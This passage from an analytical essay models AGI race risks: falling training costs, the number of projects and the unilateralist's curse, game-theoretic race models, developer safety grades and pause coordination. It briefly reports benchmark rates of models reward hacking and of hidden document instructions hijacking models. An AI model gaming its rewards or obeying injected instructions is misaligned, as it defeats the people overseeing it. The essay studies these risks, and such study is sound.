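where F is the computation used in training and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family use similar methods and differ mainly in F. With k known, they could work out b for other models and see how fast it rose. In Epoch AI's summary of the result, the same capability needs about six times less training computation each year.

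The weak point is k, which rests on only 12 models, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that much of their uncertainty comes from it. They also tried a more direct method, finding the model that reached each level of capability with the least computation and tracking how that minimum fell over time. The estimates ranged from a 2-fold to a 400-fold reduction a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the team considered them unreliable because it had so little data.

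Another analyst preferred the direct method and applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from the company Artificial Analysis. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with the best data was nearly 60-fold. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models came out seven and a half months after another, did better on tests and needed about a tenth of the computation, which is equivalent to a 40-fold gain over a year.

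A critic replied that the method could not be trusted because its results ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, depending on the level of capability. Some developers had also wasted computation on their models, so anyone who matched these models later looked very efficient by comparison. Leaving out two suspected cases lowered the average from 57 to 44 but did not change the median. Even so, the analyst's and critic's forecasts for one DeepSeek model were fairly close. The analyst expected the computation needed to match it to fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic expected about 13-fold. The analyst's own range for the general rate was still wide, from 2 to 200 times a year.

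Prices for running models suggest a figure at the lower end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, and better methods alone account for a factor of about three. But methods for running models need not improve as fast as methods for training them.

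The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The direct method measures catch-up, which is how soon others can repeat a result for less after someone first achieves it. Ho and colleagues were mainly trying to measure the extent to which better methods help the leader do something new. Catch-up is probably faster, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of the model they are copying.

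### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose a training run for some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today. If the price of computation stays the same, the run must need 1,000 times less computation before its cost falls to $1 million. This takes ln 1,000 / ln 3, or 6.3 years, if the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, and two and a half years if it falls by a factor of 16.

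| Computation needed falls each year by | Years until $1 million | Years until $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 13 | 22 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Cheaper hardware shortens these times a little. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, roughly the traditional pace of Moore's law, the wait for a $1 million run falls from 6.3 years to 4.8, or from 2.5 years to 2.2.

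These dates are unreliable because the rates come from models of the last few years, and few of the records behind them cover even a 100-fold fall for the same capability, let alone a 1,000-fold one. The first savings may be the easiest, since the first developer to reach a new level often does so inefficiently. Any given ability must also require some minimum amount of computation, whatever the method, and nobody knows what that minimum is for an AGI.

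*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the pace measured by Hernandez and Brown also depends on the target score, and could differ by about a factor of ten between an easy target and a difficult one. An easy target makes progress look slow because early developers could already reach it by using more computation.

A small model may also match an old one on benchmarks without matching it at anything else. Reasoning models make the comparison harder, since they save on training partly by doing more computation each time they answer. Finally, a project with a $1 million training run costs more than $1 million, because that figure leaves out failed experiments, salaries and data. If the new model learned from a larger one, it also leaves out the cost of training the larger one.

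### Whether a hobbyist could be first

The main objection to the time-limit argument is that the leading projects keep adding computing power and releasing better models. A hobbyist who stays a year behind can always run last year's system. If the first dangerous system needs the largest data centres of its day, a large laboratory will build it, and the outcome may be settled before any hobbyist could repeat the work.

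This is a good reason to expect that hobbyists will not be first while the race continues, but Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens if the leaders stop. An AGI is dangerous because of what it can do, whether or not a better one exists, so a hobbyist a year behind the leader reaches the dangerous level a year later. If the leader waits at that level until it has solved alignment, and this takes more than a year, the hobbyist can build an unaligned AGI before the leader has finished.

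However, stopping would also slow the followers. If no laboratory trained an AGI, nobody could copy its outputs or learn from its success, so the highest catch-up rates would not apply. The followers would have to do something new with less computing power than the leaders had. They might also lose the steady supply of better models that they now learn from.

The table below shows how cheap a $1 billion run would become during the three alignment times used in the earlier illustration.

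| Alignment time (T) | Cost at the end, falling 3 times a year | Cost at the end, falling 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | $440 million | $125 million |
| 18 months | $190 million | $16 million |
| 30 months | $64 million | $1 million |

Even if the cost of training falls 16-fold a year, a run still costs $1 million after two and a half years, which a small company could afford but few hobbyists could. If it falls threefold a year, only large companies, governments and very rich people could afford a run by then. If the first AGI costs $10 billion, each of these costs is ten times higher. So over the next few years, cheaper training mostly allows medium-sized companies and more governments to build AGI. More builders means a higher chance that one of them is careless, but a government could still find and regulate these organisations. Hobbyists become a serious concern if T is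 closer to a decade.

Hobbyists would also run far fewer copies of an AGI than the leader. Someone with one graphics card might run a single copy, while the leader runs many thousands. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Having so few copies would limit the harm from a hobbyist's unaligned AGI unless the AGI could earn, rent or steal more computers.

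Open-weight releases could give hobbyists an AGI much sooner than cheaper training would. If a developer six months behind the leader built an AGI and released the weights, anyone with enough computers could run it the same day, and the developer could never recall the copies. The hobbyists' lag would then depend on when that developer chose to release the weights. Some developers are already more cautious about releasing their larger models. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service, and others might do the same as their models become more valuable or more dangerous.

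## The safety-indifferent competitor

The chance that somebody builds an AGI unsafely depends on how many projects can build one, why people neglect safety, and how much the projects influence each other.

### Reasons for building an unsafe AGI

A project's leaders could have very different reasons for building an AGI without adequate alignment work.

Some people do not believe in the danger. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of developers by an American non-profit. He also thinks some large companies exaggerate the danger to get regulations that would keep smaller rivals out. Anyone who believes this will discount a warning from OpenAI or Anthropic,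 even though those companies are often the first to see how a more powerful model behaves.

Others think the danger is real but accept it for profit or advantage. People can keep building AI even when they think a catastrophe is fairly likely. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%, and Amodei gives roughly 25% for a catastrophe. Holding such an estimate doesn't make a builder safety-indifferent, since he may be working hard to reduce the danger, or may expect others to build AGI less safely if he stops.

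A project can also do a great deal of alignment work and wrongly conclude that its system is aligned. Kokotajlo thinks this is the most likely result of building AGI in secret. The staff of such a project care about safety, but their mistake has the same effect as indifference.

Finally, someone may want to do harm, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Very few people want to kill everyone, though. A government that wants to hurt only its enemies needs a system that obeys it, which gives it a reason to take alignment seriously.

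Evidence might stop someone who does not yet believe AGI is dangerous. A large enough fine might stop someone who already believes it is dangerous but goes ahead for the money, whereas more evidence would not. Outside testers could catch a mistake that a project's own staff missed. None of these measures would stop a cult that wants to kill people, so others would have to keep AGI out of its reach.

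### Whether anyone wants an unaligned AGI

In 2021, a guest objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI except a few "omnicidal maniacs". The guest thought that everyone else wants the benefits of automated intelligence and does not foresee the consequences, so providing those benefits some other way could defuse the danger.

Yudkowsky hardly disagreed about what people want, since he too thought that many builders would not expect a disaster. Builders who don't want a disaster can still cause one they don't foresee, so it matters how soon they learn that their system is dangerous. In another message in the chat, someone asked whether the problem was that convincing everyone might take longer than the lead time. One alarming demonstration might convince the heads of five laboratories, but convincing a hundred organisations would take longer, and some of them would lose money if they were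 convinced.

The guest's idea of supplying the benefits is reasonable for companies that only want a good product, because they have less reason to build their own AI if they can buy cheap access to the leader's. It works less well for anyone who fears losing that access. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its most powerful model to foreigners, then lifted the ban about two weeks later, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that it needs a supplier at home.

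### The number of projects and the chance of an unsafe one

If each of n independent projects has a chance p of building unsafely, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the formula given earlier.

| Chance for each project (p) | 4 projects | 5 projects | 69 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 50% | 63% |
| 5% | 19% | 23% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 68% | 76% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

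For small p, the chance of an unsafe AGI reaches 50% when there are about 0.7/p projects, which is 69 projects if p is 1% and 14 if p is 5%.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah guessed in 2020 that p is near 1%. If he is right, a handful of leading laboratories poses little danger of this kind, and the argument becomes worrying only after AGI has spread to dozens of builders. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic in the 2021 chat. He said that even if the first three factions to get AGI manage not to turn it up to lethal levels, the fourth will. He gave no figure for p, but one careless project in four corresponds to 25%. At that rate, there is a 42% chance that the first three all hold back and a 68% chance that at least one of the first four does not.

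Shah's figure and the one that fits Yudkowsky's picture are both guesses, and the difference between them currently matters more than the exact number of projects. The *AI Safety Index* covers nine developers. If all nine could build an AGI, the chance of at least one unsafe AGI would be about 9% using Shah's figure and 92% using the other.

The value of p also has to cover the whole period during which projects must hold back. If each of five projects has a 1% chance of giving in every year, the chance that at least one will is 7% over 18 months but about 40% over ten years. A longer alignment time is therefore dangerous even if nobody new learns to build an AGI.

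### The unilateralist's curse

A group of well-meaning projects can still act recklessly if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everybody. If each relies on its own judgment, somebody takes the step more often than is best for the group, because the agent with the most favourable opinion of the step decides for everyone and is also the most likely to have overestimated its value. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

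To see how this works, let V be the true value to the world of running a certain AGI, which is negative if the AGI does more harm than good. Each project estimates V with a random error whose typical size (its standard deviation) is σ, and runs the AGI if its estimate is above zero. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that at least one of n projects runs it is

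1 − Φ(−V/σ)ⁿ,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Projects | Harm equal to the typical error (V = −σ) | Harm twice the typical error (V = −2σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 90% |

If five projects voted and followed the majority instead, the chance of running the AGI would fall from 58% to 3% in the middle column. Better evidence would also help. If the projects halved their typical error, the harm would be twice that error instead of equal to it, and each project's chance of a mistake would fall from 16% to 2%. Different expectations about the evidence could account for much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Shah, since people who expect the evidence of danger to be ambiguous should expect a high p.

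Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the same thing happens at auctions. The winner is the bidder who valued the item most, and so often pays too much. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding lower. A project could likewise treat its own optimism as a warning. If four rivals with similar evidence have declined to run such a system, a fifth project that is willing to run it is probably mistaken.

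Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, replies that their paper concedes that history does not clearly support the principle. Many people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them turned out to be right. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity. It is weaker for AGI if the fifth premise is true, because a society can correct a bad book or medicine but could not recover from an AGI that killed everyone. If people could contain an unaligned AGI, the objection would be strong again, since conformity would delay the benefits of AGI for little gain in safety.

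Real projects are also not purely altruistic. A company keeps much of the profit from an AGI but bears only a small part of the harm, so it may go ahead even when it thinks the harm to the world is somewhat greater than the benefit. If a company requires only that its estimate of V be above −σ, its chance of going ahead in the right-hand column of the table rises from 2% to 16%.

### Influences that many projects share

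Projects do not decide independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole industry becomes reckless, in which case each project has a 10% chance of building unsafely. Otherwise, no project builds unsafely. The average p is then 1%. With five projects, the chance of at least one unsafe AGI is 4%, slightly less than the 5% in the first table. With 100 projects, it is 10% instead of 63%.

For a given average p, shared influences make it less likely that at least one project builds unsafely, and the difference is largest when there are many projects. The figures for 69 or 100 projects are therefore too high if the projects mostly respond to the same events, laws and fashions. They may be about right if the careless project ignores what the others are doing.

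A cheap, effective safety method could lower p for everyone, as could a law or a frightening accident. A cloud company that refused to serve careless customers would affect every developer that rents its computers. Laws have already had some effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. A safety framework is a developer's statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But Mistral has published none, although it is based in the European Union.

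Shared methods can also make all the careful projects fail together. If every laboratory's tests have the same weakness, another laboratory that uses them adds no protection.

Developers also imitate each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to use this to promote safety. When a recruit says that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work.

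The same competition can make developers less careful. Amodei admits that his method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that even today's best safety practices are far from adequate.

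Promises to pause are a clearer case of developers imitating less careful competitors. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. One of the index's reviewers said that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. If companies will hold back only as long as everyone else does, a single company that refuses can release the others from their promises, and a leader that would have been careful may then hurry.

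Selection also raises p. People who think AGI is too dangerous to build mostly do not start companies to build it, so the people in charge of AGI projects are probably more optimistic than AI researchers in general. If so, a survey of researchers would underestimate p. Selection continues after a company is founded if investors and customers prefer whoever releases a better model first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few companies racing for market share and investors' money, with little regulation, are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

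### Safety practices compared

The most detailed comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using published documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five companies answered. The highest possible score was 4.3. The table gives the overall result and the grades in two areas. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

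| Developer | Overall | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The developers differ least in existential safety, the area that matters most for an AGI. The reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy and scored higher mainly because they do more research and support outside researchers. The index therefore gives evidence that some companies are more careful than others with today's models, but weaker evidence that any of them would build an AGI safely.

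A low grade can also mean that a company publishes little. The Future of Life Institute says that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The index also reflects the institute's own position, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. NDTV reported that Mistral, which makes open-weight models, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing them. A company that releases open weights cannot enforce some safeguards, but it can still publish a safety framework.

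If the grades are a rough guide to p, most of the danger comes from the followers. Suppose p is 1% for each of the top three developers and 10% for each of the other six. The chance of at least one unsafe AGI is then 3% if only the top three can build one, and 48% if all nine can. This fits Yudkowsky's pessimism about the later builders.

Tests of the models themselves give a less tidy ranking. In early December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched a tracker that uses 17 benchmarks to measure how models behave as agents. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini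 3.8 Flash.

Yet Google also did best on another benchmark, which tests whether hidden instructions in a document can take control of a model. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against an open-weight model from Nvidia. One company can therefore rank near the top or the bottom, depending on the model and the test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index the same week, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model that refuses to help a criminal may still be badly misaligned, so good results on such a test would not mean that a developer's AGI was safe.

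### Developers' positions on slowing down

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most powerful models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. None of the companies offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute noted that every call for a slowdown or pause was conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify.

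A leader's statements about the danger are evidently a poor guide to what the company does. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably. Musk's company had received a failing grade two months earlier, partly because the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The chief executive of Z.ai has signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but his company has no published safety framework.

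Anthropic went further on 30 November, announcing that it had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capability work to work such as safety and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, which will make up for some of the delay. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company.

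A company shows its intentions better by accepting a delay itself than by making a proposal for everyone, but six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with pausing until alignment is solved. There is less evidence about the companies lower in the index. Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public. DeepSeek's chief executive seldom speaks in public, and the Chinese government has told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is weak evidence of what he would do with an AGI.

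Amodei says that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. But he thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

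## How a short lead affects the leader

A leader with a competitor close behind may skip part of the safety work and run its own AGI early, instead of waiting for an aligned one as we have assumed so far. If that AGI is unaligned, the leader itself causes the catastrophe, before any follower has caught up.

Even if every project in a close race would prefer to be careful, each might cut corners because it expects to lose otherwise. Governments could reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

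### A race between teams that want to be safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

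The size of m determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If m is 10, a team gains little by dropping its precautions, because differences in skill have a much larger effect. If m is 0.1, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by being slightly less careful.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

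A team with no rivals would choose total safety, since it would win anyway. With rivals, the teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### What the teams know about each other

Suppose that everyone knows every team's capability, and that the leader's is higher than the second team's by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So the second team will undercut the leader if

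s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a 20% chance of success to none. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6.

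At the other extreme, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team cuts its level by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth es. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss at the equilibrium safety level, s = m/(en), again capped at 1.

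If each team knows only its own capability c, the equilibrium safety level is s = c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks.

Take m = 2, e = 1 and two teams. With no information, both teams choose total safety and there is no risk. If each knows its own capability, it chooses c/2. The winner has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety level is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If everyone knows everything, the probability density of a gap Δ is (2 − Δ)/2, and gaps above 1 carry no risk. The total risk is therefore

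∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12.

The table gives the risk of disaster for m = 2 from the formulas in the 2013 paper.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information about the teams' relative strength raises the risk because it gives some teams a reason to cut safety. A team that doesn't know how strong it is has to allow that it may be the strongest, in which case cutting safety would endanger a race it was about to win. If it knows it is weak, it has less to lose, since it would seldom win anyway. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

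More teams also mean a closer race. With m = 2, the average gap between the top two is 2/3 when there are two teams and 1/3 when there are five. Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that knowing other teams' capabilities raises the risk. If enmity and m are both low, the race can be safer when all teams know each other's capabilities than when each team knows only its own.

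Because the most capable team wins in all of these cases, the followers never build anything, and all of the danger comes from the leader's haste.

### The leader's safety in months

The model contains no dates, but a lead in time can be roughly converted into its units of score. Total safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If total safety takes a project the alignment time, T, then a leader that is ahead by time L has a lead of L/T units. The leader's chance of building an aligned AGI is then L/(eT), up to 100%.

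| Lead (L) | T = 9 months, e = 1 | T = 18 months, e = 1 | T = 18 months, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| 7 months | 78% | 39% | 78% |

A lead of three months is close to the longest recent lead among American laboratories, and seven months is the average American lead over China. At e = 1 the leader is completely safe only if L is at least as long as T, which is also the condition for beating a careless follower in the original argument. The translation assumes that doing half of the safety work gives half the chance of success. If most of the chance of success comes from the last month of work, a leader that stops early has a much lower chance than the table suggests.

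The result depends heavily on enmity. With a three-month lead and an 18-month alignment problem, the leader can choose total safety if e is 1/6 or less. People at OpenAI would presumably much rather Anthropic built an aligned AGI than have everyone die, so e between the two companies ought to be low. It may be higher between the American and Chinese governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the size of the winner's advantage, in a model of two countries, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

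Companies may nevertheless behave as if e were high because they want profit. They may also underestimate the danger. The teams in the model know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, whereas a real project could halve its testing and believe the risk had hardly changed.

### Close races and desperate followers

In the 2013 model, the risk is highest when the top two teams are level. In some later models, the follower can win by gambling, so a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one.

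Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when states use a powerful technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if the states are very hostile and the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, the follower will take safety risks to try to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. They also found that making a technology safer can lead states to take more risks with it, which removes some or all of the benefit. Similarly, a nervous leader with a better alignment method might run its AGI earlier.

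Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) reached a related result in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers divide their spending on computing power between safety and performance, so safety acts as a tax of the kind Cotton-Barratt describes. According to a summary by one of the three, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, safety tends to be highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage. It is lower when the developers are evenly matched, and can be lowest when one has a small advantage, because the others may then give up safety to catch up.

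This makes it risky to give a favoured developer only modest help. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the developer's rivals no longer threaten it. A smaller subsidy may only frighten those rivals into taking more risks. Jensen and colleagues found that this can happen even if the favoured developer is somewhat more safety-conscious than the others. Helping a developer usually improves safety only if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals or already more productive.

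A higher price for computing power can also make developers either safer or less safe. If all the developers are alike, it makes them safer only if performance grows faster than safety as they spend more. In that case, large projects are less safe than small ones, and a higher price helps by making every project smaller. If safety grows faster than performance, a higher price makes the developers less safe.

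Some experimental evidence suggests that followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. A game cannot show what a company would do with billions of dollars and its employees' lives at stake. Still, the result fits the later models better than the 2013 one, in which only the leader's safety affects the outcome.

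A leader could try to make its follower less desperate. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, depending on the gap between leader and follower.

The number of competitors may matter as much as the distance between them. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay its own entry and let its rivals do the experimenting. The leading AI laboratories,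 which overtake each other every few weeks, show little sign of holding back in this way.

### Mistaken beliefs about the lead

A leader responds to the lead it thinks it has, which may be much shorter than the real one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the American atomic bomb project as an example. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some remained worried until after the first test. The United States pressed on partly because it feared a German bomb, although Germany was nowhere near building one.

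Fear of Germany does not fully explain the Manhattan Project's haste, because Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test. Once a project is moving quickly, it may keep going after the original reason for it has disappeared.

Something similar happened with long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own force, desperate to catch up even though it was actually the leader. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four.

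Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate a more general version of the 2013 model, in which the higher score does not always win. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first one wins is

1/(1 + exp(−d(k₁ − k₂))),

where d measures how decisive a small advantage is. At d = 0 the race is a coin toss. At d = 6 an advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.5 gives 95%. As d becomes very large, the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety level is again Δ/e.

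In this version, knowing a rival's capability raises the risk only if the race is very decisive. In one worked case, with m = 1.44 and e = 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities makes the states less safe if decisiveness (d) is above about 6, and safer if it is lower. If luck plays a large part, a leader gains less from each cut in safety, so it makes fewer cuts even when it knows a rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues think early research is usually less decisive than the final stage. If they are right, announcing progress becomes more dangerous as AGI approaches.

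They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance while testing its own system. Each state then invests less in safety, because it controls only part of the risk. These races are probably closer to the situation of AI developers, who all run powerful models long before anyone has an AGI.

### Being able to see a rival stop

Models that treat safety as a single choice leave out the possibility that a leader slows down, watches its rival and then decides whether to continue. In January 2026 Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both favoured a pause if every competitor joined it, but Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask what would make such a pause possible.

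In one model, two firms develop a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. Only further development risks disaster, so both firms can keep earning money from what they have already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

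If a firm stops and its rival is slow to find out, the rival may overtake it before responding. Because of this risk, both firms may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that the other would never stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, some improvements in monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise be possible.

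*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which the firms can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than a firm can advance its capabilities, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed the level that research has made safe. In one kind of equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A leader may therefore use up its whole lead by pausing, even if no law requires it to, but it may already be taking some risk when it stops.

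As a rough calculation, suppose that two evenly matched firms would increase their profits by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both kept to the speed of safety research. Both would do better by holding back if racing added a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year. But either firm could gain extra profit at its rival's expense by speeding up alone. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

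Such restraint is harder to maintain when laboratories keep finished models to themselves. A firm that can hide its progress for several months can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information still applies to a laboratory's benchmark scores, because a rival that sees them may conclude that it has to hurry. Evidence that the laboratory has stopped training is much less likely to have that effect.

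### The cost of racing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much competition might shorten the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months. A common rule limiting the share of computing power that each laboratory spends on capability research would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

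These numbers are illustrative, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories would choose to spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show that laboratories will race at this speed, only what must motivate them if they do. At that speed, one more month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Impatience and each laboratory counting only its own share of the harm explain less than a tenth of the willingness to give up that month, so the rest has to come from the prize for being first.

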